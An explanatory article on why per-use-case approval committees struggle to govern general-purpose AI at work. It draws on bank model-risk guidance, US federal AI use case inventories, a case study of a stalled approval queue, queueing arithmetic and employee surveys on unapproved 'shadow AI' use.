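# Why use case approval breaks down for general-purpose AI models and unapproved use at work

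## What use case approval is and what it assumes

Use case approval is a procedure by which an organisation decides, one use at a time, what its staff may do with artificial intelligence (AI). Someone proposes a use, reviewers rate its risk, and a committee permits or refuses it before it starts. A use case is a described purpose for which a particular group uses an AI tool with particular data. "Complaint handlers summarise customers' letters with a chatbot" is a use case. The chatbot alone isn't one, because the same chatbot poses a different risk when the recruitment team gives it job applications. Banks and public bodies run procedures of this kind, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases.

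The procedure suits software that does one job, but much of the AI that people now use at work is general-purpose. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks on request without being rebuilt for each one. Most people use these models through a chatbot in a web browser.

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 employees and one committee that can decide 20 AI proposals a month, or 240 a year. Any of the employees can open a chatbot in a browser.

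### How an approval runs

Suppose the firm's complaints team wants an AI tool to summarise customers' letters and draft replies. The team leader fills in a proposal form, which has fields for the purpose, the users, the data that will go in and what will happen to the output. Banks have a recent template for such a form. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI. Under it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is and is not designed to do, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official name for AI in general,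 and implies nothing about how clever the system is.)

An analyst then rates the proposal's risk, usually as low, medium or high, based on how bad a wrong output would be, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how sensitive the data are. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a rating may depend on consequences and the amount of human oversight, and need not follow technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-following program that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. The complaints proposal is rated medium because a bad summary could cost a customer a refund, but a handler can still read the letter.

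Specialists then review it. Lawyers check the vendor's contract and whether the firm has to tell customers about the tool. Security staff check where the text goes and who can log in. Privacy staff ask whether the tool needs the customer's name and how long the vendor keeps the data it receives.

The committee reads their comments and decides. It can approve or reject the use, but the most useful answer is often approval with conditions, such as that a handler reads every draft before it goes out, nobody pastes in medical records, and the trial ends after six months. A secretary records the decision in a register, along with the name of an owner, who is responsible for the use from then on. The committee reviews the decision on a set date, or sooner if something material changes, such as the data, the vendor's model or the group of users.

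An organisation does all this to stop harmful uses before they start, attach conditions to the rest, have a named person accountable for each, and know what is in use. The committee does the first two in its meetings, so one can judge its work on them by reading the minutes. If it has never refused a use or attached a condition, it is probably only recording decisions that others have made.

Accountability and knowledge depend on the register, which can fail without anyone noticing. It holds only what people submitted, so gaps can go unseen until somebody compares it with another record, such as the firm's network logs. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in the banking trade paper American Banker, observes that most institutions already have an AI committee, a ban on unsanctioned tools and a list of permitted ones, and argues that these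 can give a false impression of control. It judges a bank's control by whether the bank can produce an auditable inventory that covers browser extensions and personal accounts, and whether it can name the one human accountable for each AI system in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

### Where the habit comes from

Bank supervision shows the reasoning behind use case approval in its most developed form, though not every organisation copied its procedure from banks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main US bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. The American Banker columnist traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on risk models that underestimated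 how many things could go wrong together, without challenging those models hard enough.

A "model" here is a statistical tool, such as a credit score, and is very unlike a chatbot. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds, and had to be monitored. Validating a model means checking that it performs as expected for the bank's intended business use. For a model that estimates the chance that a car loan applicant will default within two years, the validator examines its assumptions and data (conceptual soundness), compares its estimates with actual defaults (outcomes analysis), and keeps checking it as customers and the economy change (ongoing monitoring). If the bank then wants to use the model for mortgages, the old validation doesn't automatically carry over, because it tested a different use on different borrowers.

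SR 11-7 was formally non-binding guidance, but in practice it was firmer than that. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as the American Banker column recounts. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes heavy spending on periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures. It also reports complaints that supervisors and banks were applying the text more prescriptively than its drafters had intended, especially at small banks. After fifteen years of this, risk departments would be used to handling a new model with a form, a validator and an entry in the inventory.

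On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Much of the old procedure remains. Development generally starts from a clear statement of purpose, validation generally comes before first use, and banks keep an inventory and define who is responsible for what. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and check whether its existing controls still suffice. The agencies relaxed the rest. They now expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Orrick gives the earlier figure as $1 billion), and they state that non-compliance alone will not bring supervisory criticism.

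They also left generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) out of scope because, according to a footnote, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks' existing risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

This reason is weak. It concerns how fast the technology changes, and the agencies did not argue that validating one use at a time fails for a language model. Their definition of a model would have been hard to apply to language models anyway, because it covers methods that turn input data into "quantitative estimates", and a draft reply to a complaint is not an estimate.

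Bankers disagree about how much of the old procedure should carry over. The American Banker columnist thinks the agencies were right to remove a framework that fitted language models badly but should have replaced it. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for retail banks, wanted to keep more of it. Its submission to the White House science office, *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), said that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' adoption of AI, and complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently. After the exclusion, its *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* still called many of the core principles a good starting point.

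The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carried the April guidance, said that before going further the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comment and imposes no rules. On 9 July the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and no sign of it had appeared in news coverage by early December 2026. It is separate from the request on AI in finance that five agencies issued in March 2021, which the CFPB's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* announced. In June the Daily Record (2026) carried a report, based on anonymous sources, that regulators were privately questioning banks, in writing and in conversation, about how they use AI, without yet prescribing anything.

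On 4 November the OCC issued an examiner framework, which it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance covers the other kinds. The framework sets no enforceable requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after a material change, name an owner for it, list it in a complete inventory, and give someone authority to approve it at meaningful stages. So within seven months of the three agencies leaving generative AI out of their model guidance, one of them had described a way to govern it that is again based on individual use cases. The OCC also concedes in the framework that banks keep deploying AI in uses "not previously contemplated", and it expects to revise the framework regularly for that reason.

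### What has to be true for it to work

The car-loan model and the invented firm's chatbot differ in ways that matter to a committee, and so do their users. Some users never come before the committee. Shadow IT is an older term for software, devices or services that staff use for work without the IT department's knowledge or agreement. Shadow AI is a newer term for AI tools or accounts that staff use for work without the employer's approval. Staff often do this through a personal account, which an employee holds with an AI provider outside the employer's contract and settings. Shadow AI is common enough that most banks have a policy against it, according to the American Banker columnist.

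Use case approval assumes that a system has a bounded purpose. Reviewers can rate the car-loan model because one sentence describes what it is for. A general-purpose model's purpose can't be described that way, so the committee must either approve the tool while knowing little about how it will be used, or approve one use while the tool's other abilities remain easy to access. With shadow AI, nobody has written down a purpose at all.

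Use case approval assumes that a tool's inputs can be foreseen. The car-loan model receives the same fields for every applicant, and its validator can test it on past applicants whose outcomes the bank already knows. A chatbot receives whatever an employee types or pastes. The Consumer Bankers Association accepts that testing every scenario before deployment may be harder, but replies that banks have long experience with uncertainty and probabilities. That is a fair reply where a bank can watch the tool in use and correct it, but not for shadow AI, because the employer never sees what goes in.

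**Use case approval assumes few requests.** A credit model takes specialists and a budget to build, so a review adds modestly to an already high cost. With a general-purpose model, an employee can start a new use by typing one sentence, and the review can easily take longer than the task. The invented firm's committee has time for one decision a year for every 42 employees. Shadow AI never enters the committee's queue, so a chairman could mistake a short queue for low demand. Even banks found that the old definition covered small things. Orrick notes that the narrower definition of April 2026 may exempt simple rule-based systems and spreadsheet calculations from full treatment.

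**A stable product.** An approval applies to the product as it was when reviewers examined it. The bank decides when to rebuild its car-loan model, but a vendor can replace the general-purpose model behind a chatbot, or add features to it, on its own schedule. An update can even turn a chatbot into an AI agent, which is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often with its user's access rights. A chatbot that the committee approved for drafting replies may then be able to read the mailbox and send the replies itself. The procedure includes a review after a material change, but only if somebody notices the change and reports it. Tools that staff brought in themselves are not in the register, so there is no entry to reopen.

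**Use case approval assumes that staff ask first.** Hardly anyone at a bank could deploy a credit model in secret, because it needs customer data, developers and a connection to the lending system, and each of those involves a colleague who would expect to see the paperwork. Staff asked partly out of good discipline and partly because the model was so hard to build. Employees can use a general-purpose model in a browser without involving any of those colleagues, and doing so without asking is called shadow AI. At the invented firm, a complaint handler who wants a letter summarised this afternoon can wait for a committee that takes 20 proposals a month, or use a model in the browser straight away.

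## Defining a use case and getting through the review queue

Before the complaint handler's request can join the committee's queue, somebody has to decide what counts as one use case. It could be summarising a letter, summarising and replying together, or everything the complaints team does with the chatbot. Narrow definitions make the queue longer, while broad ones mean that each approval permits things the reviewers never looked at.

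### How large is one use?

The AI company Anthropic publishes a regular study of what people do with its chatbot, Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) matched a sample of conversations from November 2025 to a standard US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation and found more than 3,000 different work tasks. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as an explanation, a report or an email, and used a little over 30 categories. An IT department would probably count Claude as a single entry. At 20 decisions a month, the invented firm's committee would need one slot to review that single entry, about six weeks to review the 30 or so categories, and about twelve and a half years to review the 3,000 tasks.

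Those conversations come from people worldwide, many of them using Claude for private purposes, so one firm's staff would use it for fewer tasks. The committee still couldn't approve the popular tasks and ignore the rest. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% by February 2026, partly because coding work had moved to other Anthropic products and casual users had joined. Among customers who connect their own software to the model, the top ten made up only 33%.

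If the firm approves "the chatbot" as a single entry, that approval covers both a handler who drafts a reply and a recruiter who ranks job applicants, though nobody assessed the second use. If it approves each task separately, a handler with permission to summarise letters needs another permission to translate one, and the committee spends a slot on a question it has already more or less answered.

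Ankita Mohapatra, an adviser at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, describes a team asking to use AI to produce an advertisement (*Accelerating AI governance*, 2026). Approval could cover only the image tool, or that tool together with others in the same campaign. It could also extend to every later campaign, or to the personnel department's recruitment advertising. Mohapatra doubts that there is a right boundary. In her experience, the organisations that run smoothly chose a boundary deliberately and got every reviewer to agree to it.

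Some boundaries are still worse than others. A committee can check a boundary by asking whether the same conditions would suit everything inside it. Summarising customers' letters and drafting replies belong together, because the same handlers use the same letters and read every draft before sending it. Deciding refunds from the summaries doesn't belong with them, because a customer's money then depends on a summary the handler may not have compared with the letter.

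### How the US government counted

US federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies are run, collects the lists and publishes them together. The inventory records uses but does not approve them. Even so, the agencies that fill it in must decide what counts as one use, just as the committee must.

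OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario" in which AI advances an agency's mission, improves its decisions or benefits the public. The definition doesn't specify how broad a scenario should be, and agencies have interpreted it differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), based on interviews with federal employees, found that some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, occasionally several times, while others left them out. It also found that some listed the same tool once for each office, with different risk ratings. HHS, the federal health department, told readers of its 2024 list that "use cases come in various sizes". Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 entries in the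 2025 inventory that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot.

For 2025, OMB stopped requiring agencies to report every AI use individually. It called individual reporting "impracticable" for all the AI included in off-the-shelf commercial products, and listed 20 everyday uses that an agency may report with a single entry each, however many offices have them. They include writing first drafts of documents, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings, generating code, sorting incoming email and unlocking a phone by face recognition. Agencies must still report every other use individually, along with any listed use that meets the federal "high-impact" test. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had no such list.

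The collective entries record different information from the individual ones. For its collective entries, the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* gives the estimated number of licences in each category, which shows how widely a kind of use has spread but not what any one office does with it. The 20 categories also describe activities without limiting the data involved. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" covers both a published study and a file on an employee's misconduct. A firm that copied the list would have to add its own limits on data.

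Published growth figures for the federal inventory also need care because they use different baselines. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, which Government Executive reported as growth of 105% over the year before and Brookings as 69%. The difference comes entirely from the 2024 total each used. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline. The government's chief information officer, Clare Martorana, then announced "more than 1,700" in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), and that number continued to be cited. But four agencies were still missing. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added 240 uses from the Department of Justice, 66 from Transportation, 54 from Education and 16 from the credit union regulator. This brought the total to 2,133, which is the proper baseline.

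*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 of the 3,611 use cases as deployed and 1,479 as not yet deployed. The rest are in trials, retired or unlabelled.

Reporting rules can greatly change how many AI uses an agency lists. NASA reported 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She attributed the increase to new reporting requirements and feedback on the previous year's list, and said the new list included research and development uses that NASA hadn't reported before. The 2024 rules had excluded research and development, with narrow exceptions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that officials at NASA and the Department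 of Energy told the Government Accountability Office that a clarified definition of research had reduced their totals that year. For 2025, OMB required agencies to list research meant to build a particular AI application for their own use.

Excluding NASA, the government's entries still grew by about half, from 2,115 to 3,186, and some of that growth will reflect new use. Energy's jump from 79 to 340 probably isn't all new use, since its count had fallen under the same definition. An organisation that reports the size of its register to its board as a measure of AI adoption has the same problem, because a register can double when reviewers start counting each department separately.

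A register also has to let people find old entries. Several federal agencies give their uses no lasting identifier, so Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. It matched only a little over 1,000 uses, and the matches left out any that had been renamed.

### When an approval goes stale

An approval can become outdated when staff change how they use a tool, as well as when the vendor updates it. Changes to the task are the hardest to notice. A handler who trusts the summaries may stop opening the letters, and a few months later the team may be settling refunds from the summaries alone, without anyone having installed or requested anything new.

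Models change often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, then its top model, in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace, the model would change twice during a six-month trial. Mohapatra reports that governance teams often want a contract clause requiring the vendor to give notice before it replaces the model. Lawyers and business owners then can't agree on whether the lawyers sign off once they have asked for the clause or only once it is in the contract.

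New features matter more than either, because they can remove the safeguard an approval relied on. Between August and November 2025, Claude's chatbot gained file creation, memory across conversations, and "Skills", which customise it for a particular workflow. Anthropic thinks these additions may help to explain why people worked with it differently by November. The difference between products was larger in Anthropic's June data. In the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product for programmers where the model does more of the work by itself, the median session that produced one contained a single human instruction. If a committee had approved drafting articles because a person would steer each one, its reasoning would fit the first way of working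 but not the second, even though the approval form would be the same for both.

Six of the 12 agencies that GAO examined reported difficulty keeping their policies on acceptable use of generative AI up to date. Federal security authorisations raise a similar difficulty, because officials grant them after assessing a system at one point in time, and a major change normally triggers a new assessment. Brookings found complaints about this among the responses to a 2025 White House request for information.

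A committee can write the triggers into the approval and name the person best placed to notice each one.

| What changes | Example | Who is placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Handlers start to decide refunds from the summaries | The owner of the use |
| The users | The recruitment team adopts the complaints team's method | IT staff who hand out licences |
| The data | Letters begin to arrive with medical records attached | Handlers, and privacy staff who sample the logs |
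| The model | The vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot | Purchasing staff, if the contract requires notice |
| The features | The chatbot gains a connector, a link through which it can read from or act in another system such as email | IT administrators who switch features on |
| The vendor's terms | The vendor decides to keep text for longer | Lawyers |
| The rules | A new law or policy moves the use into a higher risk class | Lawyers and the risk team |
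| The results | Customers dispute several replies in one month | The complaints manager |

Most vendor updates don't need review by the full committee. The analyst who rated the use can check whether the conditions of its approval still hold, and return it to the committee only if they don't. If every update reopened every approval, the committee would have little time for other work.

### FinCo

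*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes in detail an approval queue that went wrong. The researchers interviewed 17 leaders in 2025 at a global financial services firm they call FinCo.

When generative AI arrived in late 2022, employees across FinCo's business units began using unapproved tools to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives worried about data breaches and regulators, and the firm took several measures at once. Its data, IT and ethics units wrote principles, such as no automated decision-making. The board asked for a company-wide AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. FinCo also set up AI Review Committees with members from several departments. Regional committees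 met monthly to decide on low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to decide on high-risk ones. The firm also built FinGPT, an internal tool that let staff try approved language models safely. FinGPT blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

A year later, according to the briefing, innovation had stopped. The policy was out of date by the time it was finished. A low-risk prototype of an AI agent, with no sensitive data, took six months to get approved. Employees needed separate sign-offs from the legal team and a review committee before they could open FinGPT at all, even though its built-in controls were meant to make experiments safe. On the committees, members representing risk consistently outnumbered those representing opportunity. Proposers also had to satisfy separate criteria from the risk, compliance,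 legal, purchasing and architecture teams in parallel. Vendors began to pitch directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and shadow AI became more widespread than it had been before the firm had any governance. The board then urgently ordered a redesign of the system.

The order of events fits the briefing's explanation that slow approval drove people to unapproved tools, but the evidence is only what one firm's leaders remember. Van der Meulen and colleagues publish no count of unapproved use before or after. AI tools also became better and more familiar over those years, so shadow AI would probably have grown at FinCo even with a quick committee. The accounts of the six-month prototype and the double sign-off are more reliable because they describe a procedure the interviewees ran themselves.

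### Why queues lengthen suddenly

FinCo's delay doesn't require lazy reviewers. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from submission to decision as

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of proposals the committee can decide in a month and arrivals is the number that come in. For the invented firm, with a capacity of 20, 10 proposals a month take an average of three days each. At 15 a month they take about six days (a fifth of a month), at 18 about 15 days, and at 19 a whole month. Going from 15 proposals to 19 adds about a quarter to the committee's work and makes everyone wait five times as long.

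The formula holds if proposals arrive at random moments, independently of each other, and decision times also vary at random, with many short and a few long. The committee must also deal with proposals one at a time in order of arrival, nobody can give up, and the queue must have run long enough to settle. Real queues break all of these assumptions to some degree. Proposals come in bursts, for example after a vendor launches something. Committees meet on fixed dates, which adds a wait the formula leaves out. Even with nothing ahead of it, a proposal that arrives at a random moment waits on average half a month for a monthly meeting and six weeks for a quarterly one. Each time the committee sends a proposal back for more information, the proposal loses another cycle, and six monthly cycles are enough to produce FinCo's half-year.

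The formula doesn't apply when proposals arrive faster than the committee can review them, because the queue keeps growing. Suppose 5% of the invented firm's 10,000 employees each propose one use a year. That is 500 proposals, or about 42 a month, but the committee can review only 20. The backlog grows by nearly 22 a month and reaches about 260 after a year, so a proposal submitted then would wait 13 months. The committee falls behind if more than 2.4% of staff propose one use a year.

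Software teams have had the same problem with code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that AI agents led programmers to produce more code, but review time rose and reviewers sent back a larger share for revision. Use case approval differs from code review, but both rely on people to check work that has become much easier to produce.

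### What speeds a queue up

Adding reviewers helps less than expected if their time isn't the constraint. Mohapatra says that when a governance team takes six weeks over a review, the decision itself is seldom the reason. She says the time goes to scheduling a meeting of five people and to security, enterprise security and legal questionnaires with much the same questions. She is a consultant speaking from experience, without published data, and her firm sells a solution to the problem. Merging the questionnaires is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

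*Risk tiers* let most proposals avoid the committee. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another highly regulated organisation that sorts proposals into three tiers. High-risk proposals get full committee review, medium-risk ones go ahead on self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk ones proceed by themselves with approved tools. Reviewers choose the tier from a short form, without a meeting. At the invented firm, if two-thirds of the 42 monthly proposals skip the committee, 14 remain and the average wait is about five days. The danger is that a proposal gets the wrong rating. Proposers who want a quick answer have an incentive to describe their use as low-risk, and even careful people disagree about ratings. Two offices in the US Department of Justice gave different ratings to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.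 A second person should re-rate a sample of the low tier every few months.

*Pre-approved categories* go further by removing the form. The government's 20 everyday uses would work this way if an employer adopted them as permissions. Employees don't have to wait for approval, but a category covers anything that fits its wording. "Generating code" would include both a macro that tidies a spreadsheet and a change to the payments system.

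*Automated routing* sends each proposal only to the reviewers it needs. In Mohapatra's example, the security team approves a connector hosted by a particular vendor. The next connector from that host skips security and goes to one lawyer, who considers only which data it will reach. Mohapatra says that proposals matching a known pattern routinely make up half the queue. Diverting half wouldn't be enough for the invented firm, because 21 proposals a month would still reach a committee that can decide 20. Routing also can't start until the reviewers have agreed on the patterns, a step she found buyers of the software want to skip. If the first approval was wrong, routing quickly repeats the mistake for every proposal that matches it.

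*Look-back reviews* are the remedy for stale approvals. The organisation with three tiers revisits its projects periodically, and one of its leaders described going back after twelve months to any that had grown. These reviews also take up committee time. Suppose the invented firm has cut its committee's load to 14 new proposals a month, approves nearly all of them, and spends a quarter as long on a look-back as on a new proposal. In the second year, look-backs take three or four slots a month and the average wait rises from five days to about 11. In the third year, there are two years' approvals to revisit, which leaves 13 slots a month for 14 new proposals, and the backlog starts to grow again. So approvals need expiry dates, and somebody has to close the uses that are no longer active.

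All four remedies shorten the wait for people who submit a proposal, but they do nothing about the handler who opened a chatbot in a browser without asking. FinCo's story suggests that a quicker queue might bring in some of those people, though that depends on why they bypassed it, and FinCo hasn't published what happened after its redesign. MIT CISR's earlier research found that organisations that had replaced detailed policies with a few basic principles made complex decisions in half the time of those that hadn't. That comparison concerned policy in general, and well-run organisations may be better both at simplifying policy and at deciding quickly.

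### What a committee is still good for

MIT CISR calls its alternative "minimum viable governance", the least governance that manages the risk while leaving the organisation able to spot and take opportunities. Van der Meulen and colleagues want mechanisms that an organisation can change or retire quickly. They also want organisations to build oversight into the tools, coordinate between departments, and consider what they lose through delay. They don't argue for abolishing committees, and the organisation with three tiers kept full committee oversight for its high-risk proposals.

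FinCo's review committees were useful because they brought its lawyers, data staff and technologists together on each proposal. The fragmentation began outside the committees. A firm that closed its committee and left each department to run its own checks could end up with the parallel questionnaires and nobody to reconcile them. Another financial firm in the MIT research brought departments together by putting a risk officer inside its data platform's teams from the first day, and the platform later passed a full audit with no findings. That works for a large project that lasts for years, but a firm won't assign a risk officer to a handler who wants a letter summarised.

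A committee can also reject a use before it causes harm, which matters when the harm can't be undone. Logs and monitoring detect a leaked medical file only after it has leaked. *A Paralysis Prescription*, an essay on Stanford Law School's website, mostly criticises committees for friction that nobody chose, but it accepts that health care and financial services may benefit from deliberate friction. It responds to a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven oversight bodies, and argues that the result is a chain of vetoes in which each body assumes that another has reviewed the proposal carefully. Even if each of seven bodies independently approved 90% of the proposals it saw, fewer than half of all proposals would pass all seven.

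A single committee that reviews only new and serious proposals avoids most of these problems. The hypothetical firm could run it with its current members if it sent the other two-thirds of its proposals elsewhere.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

Longer decision times are the easiest warning sign to measure, but also the easiest to hide. Committees should measure from the first request, because a committee that starts counting when the form is complete can improve its average by returning forms. They should also report the slowest tenth of decisions separately, since an average full of quick approvals can hide a prototype that waited six months. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend tracking time-to-decision alongside risk incidents. They treat longer decisions and growing shadow AI as signs of too much governance, and more incidents or gaps in the audit trail as signs of too little.

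A committee that approves nearly everything might be reviewing proposals that don't need individual review, in which case it should approve them as a category. It might also have stopped reading the proposals carefully. One way to check is to give a second reviewer ten approved proposals without the decisions and count how many get the same conditions. Another is to submit a proposal with a deliberate fault, without telling the committee, such as a vendor contract that lets the vendor train its models on customers' letters.

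Comparing the answers to one question, such as "What could go wrong?", across a few dozen entries reveals copied forms. Identical answers from different teams mean that people have learned which wording gets approved. Chatbots can now write these answers in seconds, so varied wording is no longer proof that anyone thought about the question. It helps to call the proposer and ask what they would do if the tool got a case wrong. If they can answer, the copied form did little harm, but otherwise the approval has no basis.

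The last sign looks like success. Suppose 27 of the invented firm's 42 monthly proposers get tired of waiting and stop asking. The committee can easily handle the remaining 15, and once it has cleared the backlog, it can report an average decision time of six days, its best ever.

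## Measuring how much AI use is unapproved

To learn whether people who stop submitting proposals have also stopped using AI, an organisation needs a count that doesn't depend on anyone filling in a form. Published estimates of the share of employees who use AI without approval range from a fifth to two thirds, or 2,000 to 6,600 people at the invented firm. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions of different groups of people.

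### What employees tell researchers

The largest and best-documented survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the consultancy KPMG helped to fund them. In most countries the sample matched the adult population by age, gender and region. The survey asked the 32,352 respondents who had jobs how often they "intentionally use AI tools" in their work. The much-quoted 58% who do so regularly includes everyone who answered "every few months" or more often. Only 31% used AI weekly or daily, and 27% never did.

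When asked "How do you access AI tools used for work?", 70% of workers who use AI ticked free public tools, 42% ticked tools from their employer and 18% ticked public tools they pay for. People could tick more than one answer, so many of the 70% also have an employer's tool. Another question asked how often they had done certain things. It found that 44% had used AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Without people who answered "rarely", these figures fall to 31% and 42%. All of these are shares of AI users. If that group is everyone except the 27% who never use AI, the 44% comes to about 32% of all workers.

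Breaking policy is also different from using an unapproved tool. A complaint handler who pastes medical records into the firm's own chatbot breaks a rule with an approved tool. Someone whose employer has no rule can use any chatbot without breaking one. 34% of workers said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and 19% didn't know. *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a brochure from KPMG's US firm that ends with a list of the firm's services, nevertheless presents the 44% as evidence of "a significant prevalence of shadow AI".

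The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in December 2025 and January 2026. Its report puts between a fifth and a third of workers outside the "influence and governance of the IT function", according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives the same range, and also reports that 22% said their employer provides no AI tools and 31% of AI users said it provides no training. Those figures are close to a fifth and a third, so the range may summarise them. If so, it describes what employers provide and has little to do with whether their workers' AI use is approved.

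In November 2025, the research company Sapio surveyed 1,000 employees in the UK and 1,000 in the US, all at organisations with more than 500 staff, for BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving companies. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 49% use AI tools their employer has not approved. It also reports that 34% of all respondents use free versions of approved tools, though it is unclear how many of them are also in the 49%. The survey found that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Since this is slightly more than the 49% who use unapproved tools, at least a few people have probably connected an approved tool without asking.

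The highest recent figure comes from PagerDuty, which sells software to IT operations teams. Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers for the company between 9 and 20 April 2026, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. All worked outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% had used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy didn't permit it. The question covered any past use, however long ago. Janke describes the 66% as a share of office professionals in one place and of workers who have used AI in another.

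Another PagerDuty result casts doubt on the 66%. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both figures were right, almost a third of all office staff at large companies would have faced formal consequences over AI. At the invented firm, that would be more than 3,000 people, which seems implausibly high. Some respondents probably read the questions loosely or answered in a hurry, and the 66% comes from the same respondents.

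*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, which reported that 78% of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work. That figure is now of historical interest only, because it dates from the early period of workplace chatbots and because employers may allow people to bring their own tools.

| Sponsor | Fieldwork | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
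|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | Published 2024 | AI users among 31,000 people | Bringing one's own AI tools to work | 78% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | AI users among 32,352 workers, 47 countries | Ever using AI against policies or guidelines | 44% |
| BlackFog | Nov 2025 | 2,000 employees, UK and US, employers of over 500 | Using tools the employer has not approved | 49% |
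| Lenovo | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees, 12 countries, employers of 1,000 or more | Using AI outside the IT function's governance | 20% to 33% |
| PagerDuty | April 2026 | 1,250 office workers outside IT, 4 countries, large companies | Ever using AI while believing it was not permitted | 66% |

### Why the figures differ

Suppose a complaint handler summarises letters with the chatbot that the invented firm supplies, but through a free personal account. BlackFog's 49% might leave this handler out, because the tool is approved. The Melbourne figure includes the handler only if the handler knows of a guideline and admits to breaking it. PagerDuty's figure includes the handler only if the handler believes that the firm forbids personal accounts. The firm's sign-in records would show that the handler wasn't using the company account, whatever the handler believed.

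Two of these measures therefore depend on how well employees know the rules. A firm that publishes a clear list of approved tools may see its survey figure rise the next year, because staff now recognise that their existing use is against the rules. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a page of benchmark figures for company boards, adds that the figure also rises when an employer hasn't yet classified a tool that people already use.

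In the Melbourne data, improper uses such as uploading company information to public tools were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Part of that difference arises because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist. Employers may also have introduced bans because they had discovered uploads. The figures can't separate these explanations from the possibility that bans increase improper use.

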